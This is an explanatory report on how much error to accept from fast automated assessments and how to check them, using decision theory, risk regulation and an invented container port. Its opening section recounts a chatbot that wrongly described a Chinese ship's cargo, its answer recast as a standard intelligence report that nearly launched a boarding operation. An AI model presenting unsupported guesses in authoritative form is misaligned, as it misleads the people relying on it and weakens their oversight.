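# Acting on fast AI analysis: how much error to accept and how to check it

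## What does it mean to act on an analysis no one has time to check?

An automated assessment is a score, label, ranking, forecast or written analysis that software produces and someone uses to make a decision. Banks use automated assessments when they block payments, hospitals when they choose which scans a radiologist reads first, welfare offices when they query a claim, and armed forces when they pick out ships, vehicles and buildings for attention. Software usually produces an assessment in seconds or minutes, but confirming it may take hours or days, and the decision may be due sooner. People then have to decide how far to rely on a result they have not confirmed. Research on how they should decide this, and how they actually do, draws on decision theory, psychology, engineering and law.

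In the spring of 2026, during the war with Iran, US commanders read in an intelligence report that a Chinese ship in the Middle East was carrying components of a nuclear weapons programme. Lillis and Cohen (2026) broke the story for CNN in *US military had close call after using AI for false intelligence report*, and Schuler (2026) retraced the events in *AI Error Nearly Triggered U.S. Intercept of Chinese Ship, CNN Reports*. An analyst at Special Operations Command had queried an AI chatbot using intelligence related to the ship's manifest. The chatbot drew on both public sources and classified signals intelligence (intercepted communications and other emissions), and got the cargo wrong. The analyst then had AI rewrite its answer in the format of a standard intelligence report, which circulated through the military. Aircraft were in the air and armed personnel were preparing to board when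 officials looked more closely at the underlying intelligence, found the error and called off the operation.

The story rests on four anonymous sources. According to The Straits Times' *Flawed AI-linked intel almost led US to board China ship* (2026), CNN could not establish what the ship was really carrying, and US Central Command, which is responsible for American forces in the region, had no immediate comment. Some details may therefore change, but the outline is plausible enough. In this account, the familiar format apparently made the chatbot's guess look like any other intelligence product.

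Commanders have always acted on analysis they could not check. In *ai and expertise*, Martin, who writes under a pen name as a counterintelligence analyst, describes intelligence as decision-makers delegating their senses and their sense-making. A military planner cannot inspect an enemy's missiles and so depends on the people who photographed them, much as a surgeon depends on a laboratory. In those cases, though, somebody has normally examined the evidence and can answer questions about it. In the ship case, it seems nobody had properly compared the central claim with the evidence until the operation was under way.

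### Speed, opacity and checking

The complaint that people cannot keep up with AI covers three different gaps, and a remedy for one may do nothing for the others.

A speed gap opens when outputs arrive faster than people can read them. In *'Like drinking from a firehose'*, Tate and Yang describe ordinary offices where someone with a generative AI tool can produce a plausible 50-page report in 15 to 30 minutes, and an expert reviewer then spends hours reading, correcting and rewriting it. The person who wrote an advanced draft used to do about 80% of the work, and the reviewer did the rest. Tate and Yang now put the writer's share at under 20%. Reviewers who cannot cope sometimes "let it go". These figures come from an industry panel discussion and conversations with organisations, so they are practitioners' impressions, not measurements. An employer can narrow a speed gap by hiring more reviewers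 or asking for fewer reports.

Opacity means that a person cannot follow how the system reached its output. For example, a neural network may compute a credit score from millions of internal numbers, none of which corresponds to a reason a loan officer would recognise. Having more loan officers review the score would not help them understand it.

A checking gap exists when people have to act on an output before they can confirm it. Its size depends mainly on where the evidence is, how long it takes to reach, and how long the decision can wait, and depends little on how clear the output is.

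People can check an analysis without understanding it, as a mathematical proof shows. On 20 November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about the function that encodes the prime numbers. He had made the proof with the company's model Claude. *A Claimed Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Maier, 2026) explains that he published no paper, only source code for Lean, a proof assistant, or program that tests whether each step of a proof follows from what came before. The code ran to about 17 million lines. *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean* (Torres, 2026) records that the Lean community and the maintainers of Mathlib, its shared library of formal mathematics, certified the proof the next day. *Human Mathematicians Can’t Understand the AI Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Landymore, 2026) reports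 that they declared "full confidence" in it while mathematicians were still struggling to make out how it works. Nobody had to follow the code to trust it, but people did have to make sure that the short formal statement at the top was the Riemann hypothesis as mathematicians understand it.

The ship report was the reverse: an officer could have read it in minutes and followed every sentence, but to confirm it, someone had to go back to the manifest and the intercepts and work out what they supported. A fuller account of the chatbot's reasoning would have made the report easier to follow without making the cargo any less uncertain. Lean can test a proof because mathematics has an exact standard of correctness that a machine can apply. There is no such standard for the contents of a ship's hold, so somebody has to look inside or find a witness who did.

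### Bainbridge's argument

Engineers faced the checking gap long before language models. In *Ironies of Automation*, the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge (1983) wrote about workplaces, mainly process plants but also aircraft, where computers had taken over routine control and a human operator monitored them.

Bainbridge argued that an operator asked to monitor a computer's decisions has been given "an impossible task". Engineers install the computer because it does the job better than the operator, and then they ask the operator to make sure it is doing the job properly. But if they can specify the decisions fully, the computer will make them faster than a person can, take more variables into account and apply the criteria more accurately. The operator therefore cannot check in real time that it is following its rules, and can only judge, at a more general level, whether its decisions look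 acceptable. And if the engineers brought in the computer because human judgement was not good enough for this work, it is unclear whose decision should stand when the two disagree.

She noted from earlier experiments on vigilance that even a highly motivated person cannot keep effective visual attention for more than about half an hour on a display where very little happens. An automatic alarm can monitor the display instead, but then someone has to notice when the alarm fails. Making operators keep a written log does not solve this either, because people can write down numbers without noticing what they are. Skill is also a problem, because operators who once ran the plant by hand bring that experience to watching it, but their successors will not have it. Tate and Yang raise the same worry about offices where AI writes the drafts and firms stop hiring juniors, which makes it hard to see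 where the next expert reviewers will come from.

Bainbridge argued that if a person must monitor the details of a computer's decisions, the computer has to make them by methods, and at a rate, that the person can follow, even where that is technically less efficient. She was asking designers to give up some performance so that the computer would be neither too opaque nor too fast for a person to check. She thought human intervention was hopeless for failures that unfold within a few seconds. In her view, those failures need a reliable automatic response, and if engineers cannot build one and the consequences of failure are unacceptable, they should not build the plant.

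Her conclusion is strongest where checking a decision means making it again, and weaker where an answer is easier to confirm than to find. The people who certified Alpöge's proof of the Riemann hypothesis confirmed it in a day, though they had not been able to prove the hypothesis themselves. So it makes sense to ask of any particular system whether its output can be tested with less work than redoing the analysis, and in the time available.

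Baxter, Rooksby and colleagues (2012) returned to the original paper in *The ironies of automation... still going strong at 30?* because society had come to depend on complex technological systems, and used it to assess how well designers had dealt with the ironies. Language models have since changed what there is to monitor. By May 2024, thousands of analysts across the 18 US intelligence agencies were using Osiris, a CIA-developed tool that writes annotated summaries and answers follow-up queries (Fortune, 2024). Osiris worked only on unclassified and publicly or commercially available material. Nand Mulchandani, the CIA's first chief technology officer, thought such models were best treated as a "crazy, drunk friend", capable of insight and also of making things up. Two years later, the chatbot in the ship case was drawing on classified intercepts, and its output went into a report that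 set forces moving.

Bainbridge's operator could compare a temperature with its target value, but the reader of a written analysis has no target value to compare it with. She also insisted that automatic systems "should fail obviously", because a controller that keeps correcting for a fault can hide the fault until it is beyond control. Language models do badly by that standard because they present a false report about a ship's cargo in the same fluent prose, under the same headings, as a true one.

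### Who acts when nobody intervenes

The harm an unchecked error does depends partly on what happens if no one does anything. If a system only advises, nothing happens until a person acts. The chatbot in the ship case only advised; people read its conclusion and launched the aircraft. If a system acts unless a person vetoes it, an output that nobody has read becomes an action. If a system acts alone, no one can intervene before the effect, as with the emergency response in Bainbridge's fast-failing plant.

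How useful a veto is depends on how much time and understanding the person holding it has. The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), which oversees how EU institutions handle personal data, describes an example in *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025). The Boeing 737 MAX had software that adjusted the aircraft's stabiliser automatically and sometimes pushed the nose down unexpectedly. Pilots could in principle override it, but with little information about the software and inadequate training, they hesitated or struggled to do so, and two aircraft crashed, in 2018 and 2019.

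A system's advice can also become the decision without anyone intending it. In 2017 the police in Durham, England, began using software that sorted suspects into low, moderate and high risk of reoffending. Officers kept the final say in each case, but they often followed the software. The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS) borrows the term "quasi-automation" for this. It recommends that where staff rely heavily on a system's recommendations, the organisation presume that the system is making the decisions and supervise it accordingly.

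The EDPS defines human oversight as requiring at least one person who monitors the system, evaluates its outputs and can intervene. Oversight can meet this definition on paper and still achieve little if the person has automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without looking for evidence against it. Experiments have measured how strong this tendency is, but the Durham story alone does not establish it. Officers who nearly always agree with a good system may be deferring to it or may have examined each case and reached the same view, and the rate of agreement would be the same in both cases.

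For this reason researchers have moved towards a stricter notion, appropriate reliance, which means following the system when it is right and overruling it when it is wrong. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026) reviewed 22 studies that tried to measure it. The paper separates reliance, which is observable behaviour, from trust, which is an attitude, since an officer may distrust a system and still have to use it. Over-reliance is accepting wrong advice and under-reliance is rejecting right advice. A person who accepts everything from a highly accurate system will score well overall even if they cannot tell good advice from bad, and that inability will show only when the system is wrong.

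### A port that screens containers

An invented port makes the remaining terms concrete. Ten thousand containers pass through it each day, and 50 of them hold something dangerous. The base rate, meaning how common the thing sought is among all cases before any assessment, is therefore 50 in 10,000, or 0.5%. Software assesses every container and flags the suspicious ones. It flags 90% of the dangerous containers and 5% of the harmless ones. On an average day, rounded to whole containers, that gives:

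| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dangerous | 45 | 5 | 50 |
| Harmless | 498 | 9,452 | 9,950 |
| Total | 543 | 9,457 | 10,000 |

The 498 harmless containers that were flagged are false alarms, and the 5 dangerous containers that were not flagged are misses. The software wrongly flags only one harmless container in twenty, but the port handles so many harmless containers that most flags are false alarms.

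Suppose the software also gave each container a probability of being dangerous. It would be well calibrated if its probabilities matched the results, so that about 80% of the containers it marked at 80% turned out to be dangerous. Good calibration alone does not make a system useful. If 0.5% of the containers in the port were dangerous, software that gave every container a probability of 0.5% would be perfectly calibrated but wouldn't help the inspectors choose which ones to open.

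The software at this port only advises inspectors by listing flagged containers, and they choose which to open. Reading the list takes little time, so the port has hardly any speed gap. Opening containers is slow, and the port's review capacity, the number of cases its staff can properly examine in a given time, is 300 containers a day. At least 243 of the day's 543 flagged containers will therefore stay shut.

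## How much error should a decision-maker accept?

The port's software flags 543 containers a day and the inspectors can open only 300, so they have to decide about the rest using only the flag. That decision depends on how likely the flag is to be right and how much harm each kind of mistake would do. Decision theory combines the two in an action threshold, the probability above which acting does less harm, on average, than not acting. To keep the arithmetic simple, suppose for now that the inspectors can't open any containers, and that the port must either release each one or send it back.

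### The action threshold

Let p be the probability that a particular container is dangerous. If the inspectors refuse it, they make a mistake only if it is harmless, which has a probability of 1 − p. The average cost of refusing is therefore (1 − p) × C(false alarm), where C(false alarm) is the cost of refusing a harmless container. If they release it, they make a mistake only if it is dangerous, so the average cost of releasing is p × C(miss). Refusing is the cheaper choice when

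p × C(miss) > (1 − p) × C(false alarm).

Collecting the terms in p on the left and dividing gives

p > C(false alarm) / (C(false alarm) + C(miss)).

The right-hand side is the action threshold. If both mistakes cost the same, it is 50%, and the inspectors should go with whatever is more likely. The worse a miss is compared with a false alarm, the lower the threshold. Only the ratio of the two costs matters. Each cost is measured relative to the cost of the right decision, so a correct refusal counts as zero.

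Doctors have reasoned this way since the 1970s. *The threshold approach to clinical decision making* (Pauker and Kassirer, 1980) derives two thresholds for the probability of disease when a doctor can order a test. The doctor should withhold treatment below the lower threshold, treat without testing above the higher one, and test only between them. So information is useful only if it could change the decision. A book from the National Academies Press gives the example of a patient whose probability of disease will be 98% after an abnormal exercise test and 76% after a normal one. A doctor who would treat at any probability above 50% would treat this patient either way, and so has no reason to order the test.

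Vickers and Elkin turned the threshold into a way of scoring prediction models in *Decision curve analysis* (2006), because the usual measures of accuracy ignored what happened to patients. Their score, net benefit, is

(true positives / n) − (false positives / n) × (t / (1 − t)),

where n is the number of patients and t is the action threshold. The last fraction converts false alarms into the same unit as correct finds. For example, a man who would have a biopsy if his risk of prostate cancer were 20% or more, but not if it were lower, is treating a missed cancer as four times as bad as a needless biopsy, as *Extensions to decision curve analysis* explains. At his threshold, four needless biopsies cancel out one cancer found. Researchers calculate net benefit at a range of thresholds and compare the model with treating everyone and treating no one. The method is now common in medicine: *Optimizing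 Clinical Decision Making with Decision Curve Analysis* counted more than 3,400 search results for it in the PubMed database for 2022 alone.

### What the port should do

Suppose the port loses 1 unit by refusing a harmless container and 99 by releasing a dangerous one. The threshold is then 1 / (1 + 99), or 1%. Without the software, every container has a 0.5% chance of being dangerous, which is below the threshold, so the port should release them all. With the software, the chance is 45 in 543, or 8.3%, for flagged containers and 5 in 9,457, or about 0.05%, for unflagged ones. The port should therefore refuse the flagged containers and release the others.

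| Policy | Harmless containers refused | Dangerous containers released | Daily cost | Correct decisions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Follow the software | 498 | 5 | 993 | 95.0% |
| Release everything | 0 | 50 | 4,950 | 99.5% |
| Refuse everything | 9,950 | 0 | 9,950 | 0.5% |

The software is wrong in 92% of its flags, but following it still saves the port almost 4,000 units a day. Many people find this hard to believe, partly because they neglect the base rate. *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI* (Von Felten, Schöning and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of breast cancer screening in a population where 1% of women have the disease. If mammograms detect 80% of cancers and correctly clear 90% of healthy women, only about 7% of the women who test positive have cancer. Even physicians often mistake the 80% detection rate for this figure.

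Overall accuracy is a poor guide here. Releasing every container is the right decision 99.5% of the time, while following the software is right only 95% of the time. A port that chose by accuracy would therefore switch the software off and release ten times as many dangerous containers.

More sophisticated scores can mislead in the same way. *The Brier score does not evaluate the clinical utility of diagnostic tests* (Assel, Sjoberg and Vickers, 2017) examines a popular one, the Brier score, which is the average squared gap between the predicted probability and what happened. Its example is a disease that 20% of patients have, and that is fatal if missed but easy to cure. The first test detects half of the cases and flags 5% of healthy patients; the second detects 95% of the cases and flags half of the healthy patients. Among 1,000 patients, the first test makes 140 mistakes and the second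 410, and the first has the better Brier score. But the first test misses 100 cases, and the second misses 10. If a miss is 19 times as bad as an unnecessary treatment, which corresponds to a threshold of 5%, the first test does more than three times as much harm as the second. Treating all 1,000 patients without testing them would also do less harm than using the first test.

The threshold depends on the action as well as the software. Refusing a container inconveniences its owner. If the port also had the owner arrested, a false alarm might do more than nine units of harm. The threshold would then rise above 8.3%, and the same flags would no longer justify acting. Similarly, the chatbot's claim about the Chinese ship could have been a good reason to recheck the manifest, but not nearly enough to justify sending a boarding party.

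### Where the arithmetic strains

The port's costs are invented, and real ones are often unavailable. *Decision curve analysis apropos of choice of preferable treatment positioning* states that in most applications the gain from a correct find and the loss from a false alarm are unknown and impossible to measure. But a rough range may be enough. At the port, following the software is the cheapest policy as long as a miss costs between about 11 and 1,890 times as much as a false alarm, so two officials could disagree about the cost of a miss by a factor of a hundred and still agree on what to do. In other cases the plausible range will include values on both sides of the threshold, for example when a welfare office has to weigh money lost to fraud against the harm of stopping an honest family's payments. The formula cannot settle how to weigh them. But any cut-off the office chooses implies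 a relative cost for the two errors, and working it out at least lets people argue about it openly.

A total also leaves out who bears the harm. The port's daily total is 993 units whether the 498 wrongful refusals fall on hundreds of different firms or on the same few small exporters every day. Koopman and Widen (2024), in *Redefining Safety for Autonomous Vehicles*, imagine self-driving cars that halve total road deaths but double the number of pedestrians killed. They expect some of the people affected to object despite the lower total, and argue that engineers should treat safety as a set of constraints to satisfy, with total risk as only one of them. They also point to a real pattern, in which 11 of the 74 robotaxi incidents that the San Francisco Fire Department reported happened around the Tenderloin, a small and disadvantaged district. The area is also one of the busiest in the country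 for emergency calls, so the figure does not show that the companies exposed its residents unfairly, but a citywide average would have hidden the concentration. Koopman and Widen accept that constraints can rule out a system that would have saved lives overall.

Rare catastrophes create a different problem for the method. If a miss cost more than 1,890 times as much as a false alarm, the cheapest of the three policies would be to refuse everything, which means closing the port. If the cargo were a nuclear device, one expert might put the chance at one in a million and another at one in a billion. Their estimates of the expected loss would differ by a factor of a thousand, and there would be no past cases to show who was closer. Testing may not help much either. Koopman and Widen point out that the dangers on public roads may be heavy-tailed, meaning that they are very numerous but each is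 very rare, so developers cannot expect to find them all before self-driving cars go into service.

### One fault, thousands of cases

The port misses five dangerous containers a day on average, but the risk of a much worse day depends on whether the misses are independent. If each of the 50 dangerous containers independently had a one-in-ten chance of getting through, the chance of all 50 getting through on the same day would be 1 in 10⁵⁰. But suppose all the smugglers start using a way of packing that the software never flags. Then all 50 get through every day, while the port still refuses 498 harmless containers. The daily cost rises to 5,448 units, more than if the port had no software and released everything. The number of flags drops only from 543 to 498, which a busy port could easily put down to chance on any one day. Each day that nobody notices adds 4,455 units to the usual cost.

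Every copy of a program has the same blind spots, whereas human inspectors usually differ in at least some of theirs, so a trick that fools one inspector may not fool the next. Koopman and Widen cite a US recall of a driving system whose developers had programmed it to roll through stop signs at up to 5.6 miles an hour. The software did this wherever it was in use, while a human driver who does it endangers one neighbourhood. They also describe robotaxis that stopped together in San Francisco, apparently because a concert nearby had overloaded the mobile phone network. In *Women’s perceptions and attitudes towards the use of AI in mammography*, a Swedish interview study, two participants remarked that a systematic error by an AI could be catastrophic, while a single radiologist who missed a few cancers in a day would do limited damage.

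Shared software also has an advantage, because engineers who find a fault can correct it in every copy. The harm therefore depends on both the error rate and how long a fault goes undetected. A decision-maker who accepts a 10% miss rate should also decide how many cases may pass before someone looks for misses. The port cannot find those misses by checking only flagged containers.

### Limits on risk

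Safety regulators faced several of these difficulties long before AI. The Health and Safety Executive (HSE), Great Britain's workplace safety regulator, set out its answer in 2001 in *Reducing Risks, Protecting People*. The document describes three ways of deciding how much risk to allow and a problem with each. A regulator can set the same maximum level of risk for everyone, but this tends to mean planning for unrealistic worst cases. It can compare costs and benefits, but then no risk is too high if the benefits are large enough. Or it can demand the best available technology, but that would require furniture makers to keep their workshops as clean as a medicines factory.

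HSE's framework, called the tolerability of risk, combines all three. It grew out of a 1992 document on nuclear power stations, according to HSE's *Guidance on ALARP Decisions in COMAH*. HSE treats a risk above an upper limit as unacceptable whatever its benefits, apart from exceptional cases. The limit is a 1 in 1,000 chance of death per year for workers, and 1 in 10,000 for members of the public on whom someone else imposes the risk. Below 1 in a million per year, the risk is "broadly acceptable", and HSE usually asks for no further precautions unless they are reasonably practicable. Between these limits, people may run the risk for its benefits, but whoever creates it must make it "as low as reasonably practicable". That means weighing the risk against the measures needed to remove it, a test HSE takes from a Court of Appeal case about securing the roof of a mine. Regulators can favour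 safety in this comparison by insisting on a precaution unless its cost is grossly disproportionate to the benefit.

Applying the framework to the port can lead to a different result from the action threshold. The software misses 5 dangerous containers a day, or 1,825 a year. Suppose that 10,000 people live nearby and that one in every thousand missed containers kills one of them. Each resident's risk of being killed is then about 1 in 5,500 a year, which is over the limit for the public. Following the software is still much better than releasing everything, but under HSE's framework the port would have to cut its misses to fewer than three a day to get below the limit, and then keep looking for reasonable improvements.

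HSE proposes a separate limit for disasters. It treats an accident that kills 50 or more people at a major industrial site as intolerable if its estimated frequency is more than 1 in 5,000 per year. At that frequency, an accident that kills 50 people causes an average of one death every hundred years. In 2001, HSE valued the prevention of one death at about £1 million for cost-benefit purposes, which would put the risk at £10,000 a year, and the benefits of many chemical plants would easily outweigh that. The limit exists because people do not regard 50 deaths at once as equivalent to 50 deaths in separate accidents. HSE derived it from the industrial installations at Canvey Island on the Thames, where ministers had judged the risk just tolerable. HSE warned that the limit might not suit burst dams or crushes in stadiums, and there is even less reason to assume that it suits software.

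The limits also have less influence on decisions than their precision suggests. HSE says they "rarely bite" because most industries do far better. In construction, for instance, the annual risk of death was about 1 in 21,000 in 1999/2000. Public feeling can also override the limits. After four young people died on a canoeing trip in Lyme Bay in 1993, Britain introduced licences for adventure activities, although the historical risk was low. Safety consultants Stanley, Nicholls and colleagues argue in *Risk tolerability targets; misconceived, misunderstood and misapplied* that companies get the limits wrong in practice. The limits cover only deaths, so they offer no figure for wrongly refused loans or benefit claims. Their structure probably carries over best to automated assessment, with a ceiling that protects each individual and a duty to keep improving below it.

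### Should the machine have to beat people?

Many people would rather skip the arithmetic and ask whether the AI makes fewer mistakes than the people who do the job now. They disagree about whether it should have to match those people, beat them, or meet a limit unrelated to human performance.

The case for accepting as much error from AI as from people is that waiting for better AI also causes harm. In RAND's *Why Waiting for Perfect Autonomous Vehicles May Cost Lives* (2017), Nidhi Kalra and David Groves compared two futures for American roads. They estimated that introducing cars 10% safer than the average driver in 2020 would save 1.1 million lives by 2070, while waiting until 2040 for nearly perfect cars would save 580,000. Early introduction saved more lives in the long run in all 500 scenarios they tried. The result relies heavily on the assumption that the cars improve faster by driving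 more. Medical software often cannot improve through use, because regulators usually approve it in a fixed form. Kalra also acknowledged that a public backlash after one crash could halt the industry, and thought the right threshold lay somewhere between slightly better than the average driver and nearly perfect.

That worry is realistic, since people do seem to forgive machines less. At a Copenhagen hospital, new software for diagnosing arthritis of the knee misclassified its first patient. Lenskjold, Nybing and colleagues (2023), in *Should artificial intelligence have lower acceptable error rates than humans?*, then asked the radiology staff what error rates they would accept. The average answer was 11.3% for people and 6.8% for AI. The software's measured error rate was 13%, and human readers had rates of 10–14% in a research setting, so neither would meet the 6.8% limit. This was a phone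 poll of 44 people at a morning meeting, including secretaries, so it shows little more than an attitude. In a larger study, *A survey of clinicians on the use of artificial intelligence*, 64% of respondents wanted AI to outperform the average specialist at screening, and 80% wanted this when it supported a specialist's diagnosis.

Patients may care less about who makes the decision when they have to choose between concrete options. *The acceptability to patients with macular disease to have retreatment decisions made by AI*, a 2026 study, asked patients to rank combinations of features. The error rate and the presence of a second checker mattered far more to them than whether a human or an AI decided. The Swedish women were much more willing to accept a missed cancer from a radiologist than from an AI, but they were talking about how a mistake would feel and did not have to give up any accuracy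 to get a human reader.

A better reason than resentment for requiring machines to do better than people is that a machine's errors can repeat across thousands of cases, so the same error rate can cause more harm. A margin also helps protect against faults that nobody has found yet. In some jobs, the human average is a low standard. Average driving performance, for example, includes people who are drunk, tired or looking at a phone. In 2022, the Law Commissions of England and Wales and of Scotland proposed three possible standards for self-driving vehicles: as safe as a careful and competent driver, as safe as a driver who never causes an accident through their own fault, or safer overall than the average driver. Everyone who responded wanted the vehicles to be safer than human drivers in general, but they disagreed beyond that.

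*Automated vehicles* (2026), a consultation by Britain's Department for Transport, proposes the careful and competent human driver as the safety standard for self-driving vehicles. When an earlier government suggested the same standard, 56% of respondents were in favour and 39% against. Some thought it unambitious for machines that never get tired. The department replies that nobody has defined a higher standard that can be measured, and that demanding one would delay vehicles that might save lives. It cites research by Waymo, the American robotaxi company, which found 85% fewer serious-injury crashes than with human drivers over 56.7 million miles up to January 2025. On that evidence, beating the average driver is no longer a demanding test for the best systems.

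According to The Straits Times' *First global rules adopted for self-driving cars, says UN* (2026), the United Nations adopted a similar benchmark on 24 June 2026. Its first global rules for fully self-driving vehicles, which will take effect in January 2027, require the vehicles to be at least as safe as a competent and careful human driver. But vehicles can compare well with human drivers overall and still produce bad results for some road users. The Royal Society for the Prevention of Accidents (RoSPA) raised this concern in its response to the British government, noting that human performance varies with experience, impairment and conditions.

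An absolute limit on error avoids the question of which human to compare the software with. It also protects people where the existing standard is poor, because a mistake harms its victim just as much if a careless official would have made it too. And it works where there is no human standard. Nobody at the port ever assessed 10,000 containers a day, so there is no human error rate for the software to match.

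A strict limit can rule out a system that would do less harm than whatever happens without it. Nolte, Brettin and colleagues (2025), in *A Review of Conceptualizations of Safety and Risk*, warn that rules written as if safety meant no risk at all could keep automated vehicles off the road, since developers cannot foresee every situation and a car cautious enough to avoid all risk would be of little use as transport. An absolute limit is therefore easiest to defend when declining to use the system is itself reasonably safe. Declining is not safe at the port, where all 50 dangerous containers go through without the software. If the software breaches the limit, switching it off would make the breach ten times worse, so the port would have to keep using it while finding a better system or more inspectors.

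## When is it worth waiting to check?

Besides the two options considered so far, refusing or releasing a container unopened, the port can hold it on the quay until an inspector has looked inside. Its inspectors can open 300 containers a day. Whether holding a container is worthwhile depends on how much harm the inspection would prevent, on average, and on what the inspection and the wait would cost.

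### What a check is worth

Ronald Howard, a Stanford engineer who helped found decision analysis, showed in 1966 how to put a price on information. He imagined a company bidding for a contract without knowing its competitors' bids, and a clairvoyant who could reveal them. The company should pay the clairvoyant no more than the extra profit it would expect to make by knowing those bids. The University of British Columbia's UBC Wiki calls this limit the value of perfect information and distinguishes it from the value of imperfect information, the kind that real tests provide.

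At the port, the equivalent is the value of checking: the expected loss that a check would avoid, before subtracting the cost of the check. Suppose that opening a container always reveals what is in it. If the inspectors would otherwise have refused the container, opening it helps only if it is harmless. If they would have released it, opening it helps only if it is dangerous. They will already have chosen whichever option costs less on average, so the value of a perfect check is the smaller of

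p × C(miss) and (1 − p) × C(false alarm).

With a false alarm costing 1 unit and a miss costing 99, that gives:

| Probability of danger | Best decision without a check | Value of checking |
|---|---|---|
| 0.05% (average unflagged container) | Release | 0.05 |
| 0.5% (average container) | Release | 0.50 |
| 1% (the action threshold) | Either | 0.99 |
| 8.3% (average flagged container) | Refuse | 0.92 |
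| 50% | Refuse | 0.50 |
| 90% | Refuse | 0.10 |

Checking is most valuable at the action threshold, where refusing a container and releasing it have the same expected loss. A container scored at 90% is hardly worth opening, because the port would refuse it anyway and would probably be right. Inspectors might still open it to catch a smuggler or learn a new packing trick, but the formula includes neither benefit. If they want to avoid mistakes, they should start with the containers closest to the threshold rather than those with the highest scores.

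A real inspection is worth less than a perfect one, and it is worth nothing if its result can't change the decision. Suppose inspectors find only 80% of the dangerous goods in the containers they open. If they open an average flagged container and find nothing, the chance that it is dangerous falls from 8.3% to 1.8%. That is still above the 1% threshold, so the port should refuse the container anyway. Inspectors would have to find at least 89% of dangerous goods before a clean result could change the decision. The rest of the calculations assume perfect inspections.

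### What waiting costs

A check is worth making when its value exceeds its cost plus the cost of delay, meaning what the port and its customers lose while the container waits. Say that opening a container costs 0.3 units and each day on the quay costs 0.1. If the inspectors can get to a container within a day, checking costs 0.4 units and is worthwhile if the probability of danger is between about 0.4% and 60%. Without opening them, the inspectors should release containers below that range and refuse those above it. These are the two thresholds that Pauker and Kassirer derived for doctors, applied to cargo.

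An average flagged container, with a value of checking of 0.92, is worth holding for up to six days. For a load of fresh fruit, the limit might be a few hours. Information can also lose value during the wait. *Information Perishing and Replenishment*, a Stanford dissertation from a research programme that Howard led, studies how the value of information to a decision-maker falls and recovers over time. For instance, a ship's reported position may be useless by the next morning, while its manifest stays useful until the crew unloads the cargo.

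### More flags than inspectors

Holding flagged containers until an inspector is free can help during a bad week, but it cannot make up for a permanent shortage of inspectors. If the port holds every flagged container, the queue grows by 243 a day. After eight days it contains 1,944 containers, and a newly flagged one waits about six and a half days. By then the wait costs more than the inspection is worth, and the port would do better to refuse new arrivals immediately.

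The port therefore has to choose which containers to open and what to do with the others. Suppose the software assigns a well-calibrated probability of 80% to 40 of the flagged containers and about 2.6% to the other 503. The table compares five policies, leaving out the cost of the inspections themselves.

| Policy | Harmless containers refused | Dangerous containers released | Daily cost |
|---|---|---|---|
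| Refuse all 543 unopened | 498 | 5 | 993 |
| Raise the cut-off until only 300 are flagged, and open those | 0 | 11 | 1,089 |
| Open the 300 highest scores, refuse the rest | 237 | 5 | 732 |
| Open 300 at random, refuse the rest | 223 | 5 | 718 |
| Open the 300 with the highest value of checking, refuse the rest | 206 | 5 | 701 |

Raising the cut-off clears the backlog, but here it costs more than having no inspectors at all. The 243 containers that drop off the list have a 2.6% chance of being dangerous, so the port should refuse them, but it admits them instead. A higher cut-off would save money only if fewer than 1% of the containers it took off the list were dangerous.

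Opening the highest-scoring containers first does slightly worse than choosing at random, because inspectors spend 40 of their 300 openings on containers that the port was usually right to refuse. Ranking by value of checking does best, but it beats random choice by only 17 units a day and requires calibrated probabilities. Random choice works without them, and smugglers cannot predict it. How the port handles the unopened containers matters far more than how it chooses which ones to open. If it opened 300 at random and released the others, the daily loss would be 2,475 units.

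Moving 30 of the 300 inspections to unflagged containers, to look for what the software misses, would add a little under 30 units of loss a day from harmless containers wrongly refused. That is far less than the 4,455 units a day that would be lost to an undetected smuggling method.

### When to stop looking

Evidence often arrives in pieces, and someone has to decide after each piece whether to look for more. The statistician Abraham Wald worked out a rule for this during the Second World War and described it in *Sequential Method of Sampling for Deciding Between 2 Courses of Action* (1945). Under his rule, the investigator first decides what risks of a wrong decision are acceptable, then collects cases until the total evidence is strong enough to choose.

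An inspector might run a series of quick tests on a closed container, such as weighing it, X-raying it or phoning the shipper. After each test, she works out how many times as likely the result would be if the container were dangerous than if it were harmless, and multiplies her running total by that ratio. She refuses the container if the total rises above an upper bound, releases it if the total falls below a lower bound, and otherwise runs another test. The bounds follow from the error rates she can accept. To match the software, which misses 10% of dangerous containers and flags 5% of harmless ones, she would refuse the container once the evidence was about 18 times as likely if it were dangerous (0.90 / 0.05), and release it once the evidence was about 9.5 times as likely if it were harmless (0.95 / 0.10).

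Clear cases finish earlier than they would with a fixed number of tests. Wald and Wolfowitz proved that, for deciding between two precise alternatives, no other test with the same error rates needs fewer observations on average. Wald set his bounds by error rates alone. If delay also matters, the inspector should move the bounds closer together and accept weaker evidence. She also needs a deadline, because an ambiguous case can take a long time even when the average is low.

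The simple form of the method assumes that each observation adds new information. In the Chinese ship case, the analyst's second use of AI produced a better-looking document but no new evidence about the cargo, so it should not have moved anyone closer to a decision.

### Petrov's five missiles

On the night of 26 September 1983, Lieutenant Colonel Stanislav Petrov was on duty in a bunker near Moscow when a new Soviet satellite system reported that the United States had launched a missile, and then four more. His job was to tell his superiors whether the warning was real. Missiles from America would take about half an hour to arrive, and ground radar could not detect them until they came over the horizon. Petrov reported a false alarm before the radar could confirm or rule out an attack. No missiles came, and the satellites had apparently mistaken sunlight reflecting off high clouds for the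 flare of rocket engines.

In later interviews Petrov gave two main reasons. He expected a real first strike to involve hundreds of missiles, not five, and he did not trust a system that the military had rushed into service. He could weigh both in seconds, without new data. A faulty sensor could easily report five launches, but an enemy hoping to destroy the Soviet arsenal would be unlikely to launch so few, so the small number was evidence that the warning was false. Nobody could call back a retaliatory strike, so it was well worth waiting a few minutes for the radar.

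One good outcome cannot show that Petrov's decision rule was sound, though people often tell the story as a triumph of human judgement over a machine. Petrov said he had put the odds of a real attack at about 50–50, and much of what we know about his reasoning comes from him. He didn't just wait for more evidence; he told his superiors that there was no attack. If he had been wrong, they would have lost some of the little time they had. Reporting "Unconfirmed, wait for radar" would have matched his evidence better, though he may have had good reason to fear how nervous superiors would react.

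### Reversible first steps

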